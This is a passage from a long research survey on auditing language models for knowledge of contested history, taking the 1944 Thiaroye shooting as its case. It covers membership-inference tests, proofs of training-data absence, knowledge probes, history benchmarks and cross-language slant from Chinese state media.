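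*Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues found these tests barely beat chance at telling texts a model had trained on from texts it had not, when both came from the Pile. They attributed this to the model training about once on a very large corpus, and to near-duplicates that make the two groups hard to distinguish.

Mismatched comparison texts can make a test look worse as well as better. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts, the AUC of individual scores changed by up to 0.42 on some kinds of text. For one collection of math web pages, removing the matching raised the loss score's AUC by 0.29 but lowered the compression-adjusted score's AUC by 0.31. An auditor therefore cannot correct for a mismatch by subtracting a standard amount.

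This is a serious problem for contested history. The texts easiest to rule out of a closed model's training data are those written after training ended, such as the Senegalese committee's report of October 2025 for a model trained in 2024. But comparing the report with old newspaper articles would have the same flaw as WikiMIA. It would be better to compare published archival documents with newly transcribed ones from the same archive that were never online. The two groups might still differ if historians had published the most dramatic documents first.

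### What a missing flag shows

Suppose a test flags 5% of texts that were in the training data and 1% of texts that were not, close to the 3.8% and 1% that Banaei and colleagues measured. A flag multiplies the odds that a text was in the training data by 5. If the test doesn't flag a text, the odds that it was not in the training data rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because the test also fails to flag 95% of the texts that were.

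If the auditor began with a 20% probability that the corpus lacked the article, the odds formula for silence lowers it to about 4.8% after a flag and raises it to about 20.7% after no flag. The test can therefore provide useful evidence that a text was in the corpus, but almost none that it was missing.

A lower threshold helps only a little. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.61, the best figure for pretraining text in Shi and colleagues' benchmark. A threshold that flags half of non-members would then flag about 65% of members. Non-members would be 1.4 times as likely as members to go unflagged, but members would now be only 1.3 times as likely as non-members to be flagged.

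Repeating a text in the training data affects detection more. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and tested them with the near-perfect reference. The last two columns below are calculated from their detection rates, starting from the same 20% probability that a text was absent.

| Copies in training | Members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | Likelihood ratio for absence after no flag | Probability of absence after no flag |
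|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.15 | 22% |
| 4 | 41% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 8 | 79% | 4.7 | 54% |

There were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, so these rates are imprecise. They still suggest that a missing flag is informative for a text that would have appeared many times if the corpus had included it. This might be true of a famous speech, but perhaps not of a widely reprinted wire story, because deduplication could have removed the extra copies.

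The trace of a document also fades as training continues. Documents that the model trained on during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Early documents had a larger initial effect because the model was changing faster, so at the end they were about as easy to detect as later ones. This result depends on the training schedule, which an auditor of a closed model does not know.

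Most of the evidence survived ordinary post-training, with 89% of the average effect remaining after Banaei and colleagues ran both models through the Allen Institute's full recipe. The recipe was not designed to make the models avoid the inserted documents, so the result may not hold for a model trained to avoid a subject.

### Pooling a thousand documents

Small differences add up over many documents. If an auditor tests 1,000 documents with the same invented error rates, the test should flag about 50 if all were in the corpus and about 10 if none were. If the results are independent, a cutoff of 25 flags would give the wrong answer less than once in 5,000 tries in either case.

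Pooling also makes a low count strong evidence of absence. Exactly 10 flags would favor absence by more than 50 billion to 1. This ratio holds only if the error rates are exactly right, the documents' results are independent, and the corpus contained either all the documents or none.

The last assumption is reasonable for some collections, because a developer may include or exclude a newspaper's archive as a whole. It is much less reasonable for pages about one event scattered across the web. Suppose 80 pages describe Thiaroye and the test flags none of them. If the only alternative to complete absence is that the corpus included all 80, the result favors absence by 27 to 1. If the alternative is that a filter kept 16 of the 80, the ratio is only 1.9 to 1.

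An error in the false-positive rate can be just as damaging. If the documents are unusually easy to predict, the test might flag 5% of them even though none was in the corpus, and 50 flags would then be no evidence of membership. Banaei and colleagues, for example, found that scientific papers they had held out still gained 0.0421 in average log-probability, because the model trained on other papers from the same source. Inserting a paper into the training data added only 0.0232 relative to its held-out partner. Testing more papers does not remove such a shift, because it moves most of them in the same direction.

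Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate. At those rates, a negative result would be 4.75 times as likely if the collection was absent from the training data as if it was present (0.95/0.20). The test needed 87 pairs when it used the earlier checkpoint as the reference. In both cases, the auditor must have a closely matching document that was not in the training data for each suspected document.

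Dataset inference, introduced by Maini and colleagues, also pools weak evidence. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how it combines several scores for each text and tests whether the suspected documents score differently from held-out documents of the same kind. A significant difference is evidence that the suspected documents were in the training data, but without one the result is inconclusive.

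Pooling is also possible with less access to the model. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing a model's completions before and after fine-tuning, and checking whether they change more for the suspected dataset than for text known to be outside the training data. The method needs no word probabilities, but the provider has to allow fine-tuning.

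*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish it so that customers can check their bills. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pieces of text, so an unusual token can reveal a source of its training text. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name.

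Researchers trained tokenizers with and without a suspected dataset, then checked which ones shared more distinctive tokens with the target model's tokenizer. Their best method had an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and larger datasets were generally easier to detect. The method could help show that a developer had used a large newspaper archive, but not that the training corpus omitted Thiaroye, because a name can appear in the corpus too rarely to become a token.

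### Testing directly for absence

Most membership tests assume that a text was not in the training data and look for evidence that it was. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, stress that failing to find enough evidence does not show that the text was absent. When they applied dataset inference to five datasets that a model had trained on, it failed to detect three of them at the 5% significance level.

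PRISM is a test for positive evidence that a dataset was not in a model's training data. It compares the model with a reference model that did not train on the dataset. If neither model trained on it, both should rank its documents similarly from easy to difficult, because the rankings depend on ordinary features of the language. Training on the dataset disturbs this ranking.

The auditor makes a copy of the reference model and trains it on the dataset while also training it to imitate the audited model. This copy approximates how the audited model would behave if it had trained on the documents. The auditor then scores every document with all three models and calculates:

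Δ = ρ(reference, audited) − ρ(copy, audited)

Here ρ is the rank correlation between two models' scores. If Δ is significantly above zero, the audited model ranks the documents more like the model that did not train on them, which is evidence that the audited model did not train on them either.

PRISM correctly identified eight datasets as absent from the training data of four Pythia models. When Shetty and colleagues tested a version of Pythia they had trained on all eight, PRISM did not wrongly report any of them as absent. But it did so for three of the four datasets they tried when they used reference models with 70 million or 160 million parameters instead of 1 billion. An auditor who chose the wrong reference model could therefore find apparently strong evidence that a dataset was left out when it had been included.

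The test also needs about 150 documents for stable results and assumes that the corpus contained all or none of them. Few contested local events have that many accounts. A suitable reference model is also hard to find, since accounts of Thiaroye published decades ago predate all modern models. An open model would work if the auditor could search its corpus and found the accounts missing. The historical models with cutoffs before 1944 certainly did not train on the accounts, but they might rank the documents differently simply because their training data contains nothing about the later world.

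### Whether a developer can prove absence

A developer has evidence that an outside auditor lacks, including a log of the training. Such a log can record the model's weights at each step and the small batch of examples that changed them. The basic update is:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch

The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to the model for each example. A checker can repeat the training steps and compare the results with the log. If they match, and no batch contains the article about Thiaroye, this seems to prove that the model did not train on it.

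Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed a gap in this reasoning in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Because each update depends on an average, two different batches can produce almost the same change. A dishonest developer could find a batch without the article that has nearly the same effect and log it in place of the real one, and the finished model would not reveal the swap. They call datasets "forgeable" if one can replace the other in this way.

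*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turned this into a way for a model's owner to deny a membership claim. Their program samples many replacement batches without the disputed example and chooses the one whose gradient is closest to the original batch's. It produced false logs that passed their checks for at least 98.8% of the examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. It failed for outliers, which have few close substitutes. An unusual survivor's testimony might be similarly hard to replace and a routine news report might be easy, but Kong and colleagues tested only images.

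The checker has to allow for some error, because computers can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation. A forgery is convincing only if its errors are no larger than these rounding errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the rounding errors for several kinds of network, including transformers, the kind behind language models. The errors in existing forgeries were much larger, often by several orders of magnitude, so an informed checker could detect them. Baluta and colleagues had argued that a checker should accept no error at all, which Suliman and colleagues consider unrealistic when the original hardware and software are no longer available.

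*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives an upper bound on the volume of possible examples that could serve as forgeries. Under certain mathematical conditions, this bound shrinks in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2), where ε is the allowed error in the gradient, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r is a smaller number that depends on how the gradient varies. If d − r were 10, making the allowed error 100 times smaller would shrink the bound by a factor of 10 billion. A randomly chosen example would therefore almost never work, and a deliberately constructed one might look abnormal.

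These replies weaken the case that forgery is practical, but they do not rule out every future method. Dixit and colleagues treat examples as points in a continuous space, while text consists of separate tokens. Nobody in this exchange tested forgery on the full pretraining of a large language model. Proving absence from a log would also require the developer to have kept the log and to let a checker see it.

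Thudi and colleagues conclude that an audit has to verify the training procedure, because no one can tell from the finished weights which data produced them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes doing this with a cryptographic record that the developer creates during training and can add to but not alter. If the training data is also open, a checker can use the record to confirm whether a particular sample was in that data. This would help with future models whose developers agree to it, but not with closed models that already exist.

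A developer may also claim to have removed a text's influence after training, a process called unlearning. Auditors often run a membership test on such a model and count a negative result as successful forgetting. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that this is a mistake because the test can miss a text that still influences the model. The test is trained to distinguish ordinary members from non-members, but unlearning can leave a text's internal representation unlike either.

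Sun and colleagues instead estimate what share of the unlearned texts' representations resembles those of texts that were never in the training data, which requires white-box access. Their argument concerns removal after training rather than omission from the corpus. But training a model to avoid an event might also change how it represents texts about that event, and a membership test calibrated on other subjects could then fail to detect that those texts were in the training data.

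### A missing document and missing information

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a particular text was in the corpus. The corpus might lack a given article about the shooting at Thiaroye but include another page that paraphrased it and kept every fact. Ke and colleagues note that a lightly edited copy can preserve the sensitive information in a text without matching its wording. To establish that the corpus omitted the shooting, the auditor would have to show that every page describing it was missing, including pages the auditor had never found.

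A model can sometimes reproduce a passage whose exact text was not in its training data, because near-copies and fragments can supply enough information to reconstruct it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed passages from a model's training data with filters that looked for matching sequences of words, and found that a model could still complete some text that such filters classified as absent. The researchers also trained a model to complete six chosen passages without including those passages in the training data as matching sequences.

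A positive result can lead researchers to overestimate what the model saw or learned. The corpus may contain an article that reports only the colonial authorities' toll of 35 dead, so finding it there would not show that the model trained on the higher estimates. A trace as small as the 2% rise that Banaei and colleagues measured also does not show that the model can recall any fact from the document.

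## What questions and internal probes reveal about missing knowledge

An auditor who cannot find out which texts a model was trained on can still test which facts it learned. If the developer had no evident reason to make the model avoid an event, suppression is unlikely. The remaining explanations for a wrong answer are that the training data left the event out, that the model learned the text about it poorly, or that it failed to recall what it had learned.

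### How accuracy depends on the number of documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

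The researchers also deleted every document relevant to some of the questions and trained a new model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. An omission is therefore easiest to notice when the missing fact would otherwise have been well covered, which is seldom true of a local massacre. Even for well-covered facts, one error is weak evidence of an omission. If a model always failed on facts its corpus lacked, an error from BLOOM-176B would be 1.3 times as likely with no relevant documents as with 10, and only about 2.2 times as likely as with 10,000.

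Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and coverage in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference for whether it existed and was relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. A much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, did better on both topics, scoring 0.90 and 0.43, but the gap between them was about the same size.

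### From errors back to document counts

Running the formula backwards, from a model's errors to the amount of training text, gives only a very rough estimate. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a quality of 0.50, the estimate is about 220,000 works on the topic. But the formula explains only 60% of the variation, and in the middle of its range actual scores typically differed from the prediction by about 0.18. With an error of up to that size in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from about 5,000 works to about 10 million. S is also only a stand-in for the training data, which Smith and colleagues could not examine.

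Asking a model to compare subjects works better than asking it for absolute estimates, at least for famous subjects. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two Olmo models. The researchers then gave the models many pairs of names and asked which name in each pair was more popular. The larger model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the true counts, but only 0.31 among the rarest 200 names of each type. The overall correlation is also higher because the researchers kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common names of each type, and these two groups are easy to tell apart.

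An auditor with white-box access can do somewhat better. A model represents a name such as "John Lennon" internally as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as singer to band, a single linear formula can convert the singer's numbers into the band's. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that such formulas work well for relations whose pairs often appear together in the training data. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, a relation's formula became nearly perfect once its pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average.

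The team used the quality of these formulas to predict how often a name occurred in the corpus. About 70% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions from the model's accuracy and word probabilities alone were barely better than a simple average. The method also transferred to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus, with 65% of predictions within a factor of ten.

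Some errors were enormous. The method predicted 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes in GPT-J's corpus, which had 2,817. Princess Diana had 27,094 mentions, but the method estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. It was also little better than the simple average at predicting how often two names occurred together. This weakness matters more for an audit, because an auditor needs to know how often Thiaroye appears with the shooting, not just how often the name appears.

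Small models with annotated corpora could help researchers improve such estimates. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models of up to 1 billion parameters and a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens that marks mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities. The annotations include indirect mentions such as pronouns, which a search for a name would miss.

### Disputed names and inferred facts

A model can recall a fact about a subject under one name but not under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on pairs of questions that differed only in the name of the subject. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7%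 of pairs. Spelling differences mattered less than aliases and abbreviations.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect when they reworded whole questions. The two results are compatible, because Calderon and colleagues did not design their rewordings to test different names for the same subject. For contested history, an auditor should therefore put more effort into varying names than into rewording sentences. A model trained mostly on accounts of a "mutiny" at Thiaroye may do badly on questions about a "massacre". Nishida and colleagues did not test disputed names for events, so the size of this effect is unknown.

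Correct answers can mislead as well, because a model may infer a fact that no document stated. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model that used scattered clues in its training data to work out that an unnamed city was Paris. The researchers found this ability unreliable, especially when smaller models faced complex problems. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) casts more doubt on whether models can combine facts they learned separately, such as Joe Biden's birth year and the fact that Stephen Hawking was born the same year. The possibility of inference is another reason to ask for details that a model could not predict, such as a victim's name.

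### What history benchmarks measure

The largest test of global history draws on Seshat, a databank that scholars compiled on past societies. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser et al., 2024) uses about 36,000 data points on 600 societies, with more than 2,700 scholarly references. Each question is about whether a society had a certain characteristic in a given period, and the four possible answers are present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent (Stanford AIMS Lab, *HiST-LLM*).

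Balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight, ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 25% for guessing. The more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa. A shortage of training text about those regions is a plausible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because models also did better on earlier periods, about which less information exists.

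Ortu and colleagues found a sharper regional pattern in their benchmark of contested events. Answers failed to match the factual narrative 38.4% of the time for 50 events in Guinea and 11.4% of the time for 75 events in Germany. The researchers chose Guinea as a country with limited documentation. They suggest that thin English-language documentation, international consensus about some events, and explicit rebuttals of some revisionist claims could partly explain the difference. Iran had the highest rate, 52.7%, but the benchmark includes only one event from there.

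Each event appeared in 11 kinds of request. Museum labels and social media posts were among the least factual, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most factual. A model that leaves the death toll out of an 80-word label may include it in a longer text, so a gap in one answer is poor evidence of a gap in the corpus. The grading also makes missing knowledge hard to identify, because it has no grade for a model that does not know the event. After an initial pass-or-fail judgment, AI judges sorted the failures into four grades, from full endorsement of the revisionist narrative to a mostly factual answer.

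Recent models do far better on some history tests. In *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2% on Poland's school-leaving exam in history, on which human candidates averaged 44.1%. These two models did about equally well on Polish and global history, but the other six models tested scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on global history. *INCLUDE* (2024) found that an earlier model, GPT-4o, also did better on global than on regional history exams in every language tested except Telugu.

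High exam scores don't show that a model knows obscure events, because exams cover what schools teach. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that performance fell sharply from Western to global topics, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and from questions that models may have trained on to those they had not. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on 400 difficult questions about the Chinese imperial examinations and found that even the best models struggled. But research questions require skill in weighing evidence, so a low score on them is a weaker sign of missing facts.

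### Separating stored facts from recalled ones

Making recall as easy as possible without giving away the answer provides the most useful evidence about an omission. Calderon and colleagues did this by having the model complete the passage a fact came from. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

A failure on this test can be much more informative than a failure to answer direct questions. The table uses the study's results to estimate how informative each failure is, starting from a 20% probability that the corpus lacked a fact. The estimates assume that the corpora contained all the Wikipedia facts in the study, and that a model fails 98% of the time on facts its corpus lacked.

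| Model and facts | Test | Failure rate | Likelihood ratio for absence | Probability of absence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-visited pages | Completing the source passage | 5.5% | 18 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-visited pages | Answering all four direct questions | about 40% | 2.4 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, all pages | Completing the source passage | about 23% | 4.3 | 52% |
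| Gemma 3 1B, all pages | Completing the source passage | about 85% | 1.2 | 22% |

The Gemma rows show why a fact missing from a model was not necessarily missing from its corpus. The two models belong to the same family, but the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store most of what the 27-billion-parameter model could reproduce. The first row is probably too optimistic for contested local history, which Wikipedia often barely covers.

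Asking a model the same question many times can also uncover stored facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that a correct answer can be so improbable that a model almost never gives it, and that further training on the model's own rare correct answers can make it reliable without supplying new facts. But more attempts produce more lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a detail, it will get it right at least once in 16 independent attempts 56% of the time. An auditor should therefore count how often the correct answer appears and compare that with how often equally plausible wrong answers appear.

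Letting a model reason before it answers helps distinguish facts it has stored but can't recall directly from facts it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tested models trained for reasoning on facts they could not recall directly, and found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but only 5–20% of the others. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least-visited pages and 11.3 for the most-visited.

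Models usually recognize a fact more easily than they recall it. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the questions were multiple-choice, most models did at least as well on the reversed ones. A model that cannot say where French troops shot African infantrymen in 1944 might therefore still pick Thiaroye from a list of camps. Guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time, and more often if only one option were in Senegal.

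A hint can be as small as the first token of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reports that giving 16 open models this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. Replacing the correct token with a random one lowered accuracy. But the hint gives away information, so a model that has never read where the 1900 Olympics took place might still guess Paris if told that the answer begins with "P".

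The researchers addressed this by pairing questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and testing each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model considered the right and wrong tokens about equally likely. Four models continued the right token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Information in the hint cannot fully explain this, so the models had stored something about many of the answers. For any single question, though, a preference for the right token is weak evidence that the model has some knowledge of the fact. If a model prefers the right token 65% of the time on facts it has some knowledge of and 50% of the time on facts it lacks, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3.

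### Signs that a name is familiar

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs of familiarity before the model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In two Gemma 2 models, some features were active for names the model recognized and others for names it did not. The features that best distinguished the two groups across people, places and other kinds of names were in the middle layers.

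Such a signal could help when a model gives no useful answer. If the features for recognized names respond strongly to a name that occurs only in accounts of the shooting, the corpus probably contained at least one such account. "Thiaroye" is a poor choice because the model could have learned it as the name of a suburb. The name of an officer or victim would be more specific, but a model may not recognize a name that appeared only a few times in its training data. A signal of unfamiliarity can therefore reflect either absence from the corpus or poor learning, as can a wrong answer or high surprisal.

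### Testing a little-known massacre against matched controls

All these tests are limited because the auditor does not know how often the model would fail on an equally obscure event that its corpus did cover. The auditor can estimate this rate by testing the model on control events. The following audit of Thiaroye and its results are hypothetical.

The auditor first chooses 20 uncontested events, such as shipwrecks, railway accidents and warehouse fires in French colonies in the 1930s and 1940s. Each should have about as many independently written pages as Thiaroye, in a similar mix of languages. The auditor should count these pages in a raw web crawl or in library catalogs, not in a filtered corpus. If a filter had removed most pages on Thiaroye, matching on the filtered corpus would select events that were just as scarce there, and the comparison would not show the filter's effect.

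The questions become progressively easier, and every control event gets a set in the same form:

| Kind of question | Version for Thiaroye |
|---|---|
| Open | What happened to African soldiers who returned to Senegal in 1944? |
| Named | What happened at the Thiaroye camp on December 1, 1944? |
| Specific | How many deaths did the French authorities report at the time? |
| Multiple choice | Was the reported number 24, 35, 46 or 61? |
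| Completion | A published passage about the shooting that stops just before the number |

The auditor repeats each question several times and tries every common name for the event. The passage must come from a source that was online before the model's training data ends. The auditor also writes questions about 20 invented events and assigns their answers at random, to measure how often the model gives a "correct" detail by luck. Models tend to give common details when they lack specific ones. Smith and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen3 8B, produced references by an author named Smith for all 24 topics, so a question whose answer is a common surname would be too easy to guess.

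Several patterns could result:

| Result for Thiaroye | Result for the controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every question | Most pass the completion test | Suggests omission |
| Fails every question | Most fail every question | Uninformative, because the model rarely learns events this obscure |
| Fails the named question but passes the completion test | Most do the same | Suggests failed recall, not omission |
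| Passes when the question says "mutiny" but not "massacre" | Most pass under every name | Suggests that the corpus covered the event mainly under one name |
| Gives the colonial toll but does not recognize higher estimates | Most pass similar questions about revised figures | Suggests a missing viewpoint |
| Gets only predictable details right | Any | Uninformative |

Suppose the model passes the completion test for 16 of the 20 controls but fails it for Thiaroye. Its estimated failure rate on events its corpus covered is then 20%. If its failure rate on events missing from the corpus is 98%, the likelihood ratio is 4.9, which raises a 20% prior probability of omission to 55%. If it passed for only 4 of the 20 controls, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise only to 23%.

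Twenty controls give only a rough estimate. If the model passes 16, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%, so the probability of omission could be from about 36% to 81%. More controls would narrow the range, but it may be hard to find 100 events that match Thiaroye in region, date and coverage. Some controls may also be missing from the corpus, which would make the model's failure rate look too high and the evidence for omission too weak. The auditor can reduce this problem by preferring controls whose pages survive in several open corpora.

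For the row on missing viewpoints, the higher estimates must have been published before the training data ends, so the auditor can't use the Senegalese committee's report to test a model trained in 2024. If the developer did have a hidden reason to avoid the subject, failure on every question would no longer be evidence of omission, and the auditor would need other methods, such as lie detection.

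### Who writes the reference answers

Each of these tests needs someone to decide which answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from Wikipedia, write the questions and grade the answers. They discarded a fact if a search-assisted model found more than one possible answer to any question about it. This makes grading reliable, but it would also remove facts such as a disputed death toll. Their failure rates therefore come from facts with a single accepted answer, and nobody knows how well they apply to contested ones.

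Experts can write harder questions, but their work reflects the record they rely on. The Seshat benchmark relies on published scholarship, which covers some regions much better than others. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, specialists helped produce 10,891 grading criteria for the 400 questions, or about 27 per question. Such a detailed list could show which part of an answer was missing, but it is expensive to produce, and few little-known massacres have enough specialists to produce one.

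Thin documentation can affect the reference answers as well as the model. Ortu and colleagues published a sample entry titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual narrative gives 1968 as the year the government launched it. They generated their questions from each event's title, period and factual narrative, so a wrong date could have reached the model. Some failures on Guinea may therefore reflect errors in the benchmark.

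Their grading rules also required judges to penalize casualty figures only for understatement, and to accept figures above those in the reference narrative if they reflected the severity of the event. This suits a test for denial and minimization, but in an audit of missing knowledge, a model could pass by inventing a high number for Thiaroye, while one that accurately reported the colonial count of 35 might fail.

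An answer key for Thiaroye should therefore record who gave each figure and when. "At least 35" matches what the French authorities reported in 1944 but is wrong as a summary of current research. French and Senegalese historians could write separate keys, and the auditor could score the model against both. If the model fails on points where the keys agree, those failures may reflect gaps in its knowledge. Where the keys differ, a low score on one may only show which historians the model's sources followed.

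## Comparing a model's answers across languages and scripts

An auditor can also ask a model the same question in two languages. Censors control what people publish in one country, and so mostly in one language, but they have little control over accounts of the same events in other languages. Models tend to draw more on text in the language of the question, so if censorship distorted the text in one language, a model's answers in that language may differ from its answers in others.

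Comparing a model's answers across languages can suggest a gap in one language's training data. If a model gives unguessable details of a massacre in English but not in Chinese, its corpus covered the massacre, and the auditor has to explain why the Chinese answer omits them. The comparison cannot reveal an event missing from the whole corpus, because the model would have no information about it in any language.

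Most of the evidence concerns China, where the government spreads its own account of events and removes rival accounts. Only removal creates gaps in a model's training data, but both practices can make the model's answers in Chinese more favorable to the government.

### Official text in a Chinese corpus

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how official text affects models. They call news that the state has scripted or curated "state-coordinated media". Their collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

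The first study searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1). Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied from the other or both had copied from a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

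More than 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Most of the matches shared only some passages with the official text, and about 12% came from a known government or news website. A developer who excluded all those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

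The matches outnumbered documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because deduplication can remove a Wikipedia page and keep a copy from another site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text instead of its web address, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Developers of commercial models could have filtered this material out, so the second study tested whether five GPT and Claude models had memorized it. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether its continuation was close to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

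Many of these phrases are slogans, such as one about upholding Xi Jinping Thought, which a model could have learned from any of thousands of pages. The result is good evidence that the models trained on official language, but a completed slogan doesn't show which article a model learned it from. The researchers got similar results with longer phrases and with randomly chosen paragraphs from scripted articles, and slogans alone explain those results less well.

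### Adding official text to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on CulturaX documents that did not match the official collection. They then gave all the versions the same post-training in English.

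For each of three sets of documents, GPT-4o compared the answers of a model trained on that set with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. The 144 prompts were in Chinese and about China. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favorable, but by less.

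One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 CulturaX documents. The version trained on unscripted state media answered no and described the system as a hybrid, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese. It reached English too, so an English answer does not reliably show what the model would have said without the Chinese text.

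This experiment shows that official text can cause a slant, but not how much of a commercial model's slant it causes. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered through a much larger corpus.

### One question in two languages

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in both English and Chinese. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that was more favorable to the subject. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries.

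A larger version used 828 prompts about six countries, with AI models as judges. On questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider for the larger model from each developer. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

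The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese prompts again produced more favorable answers.

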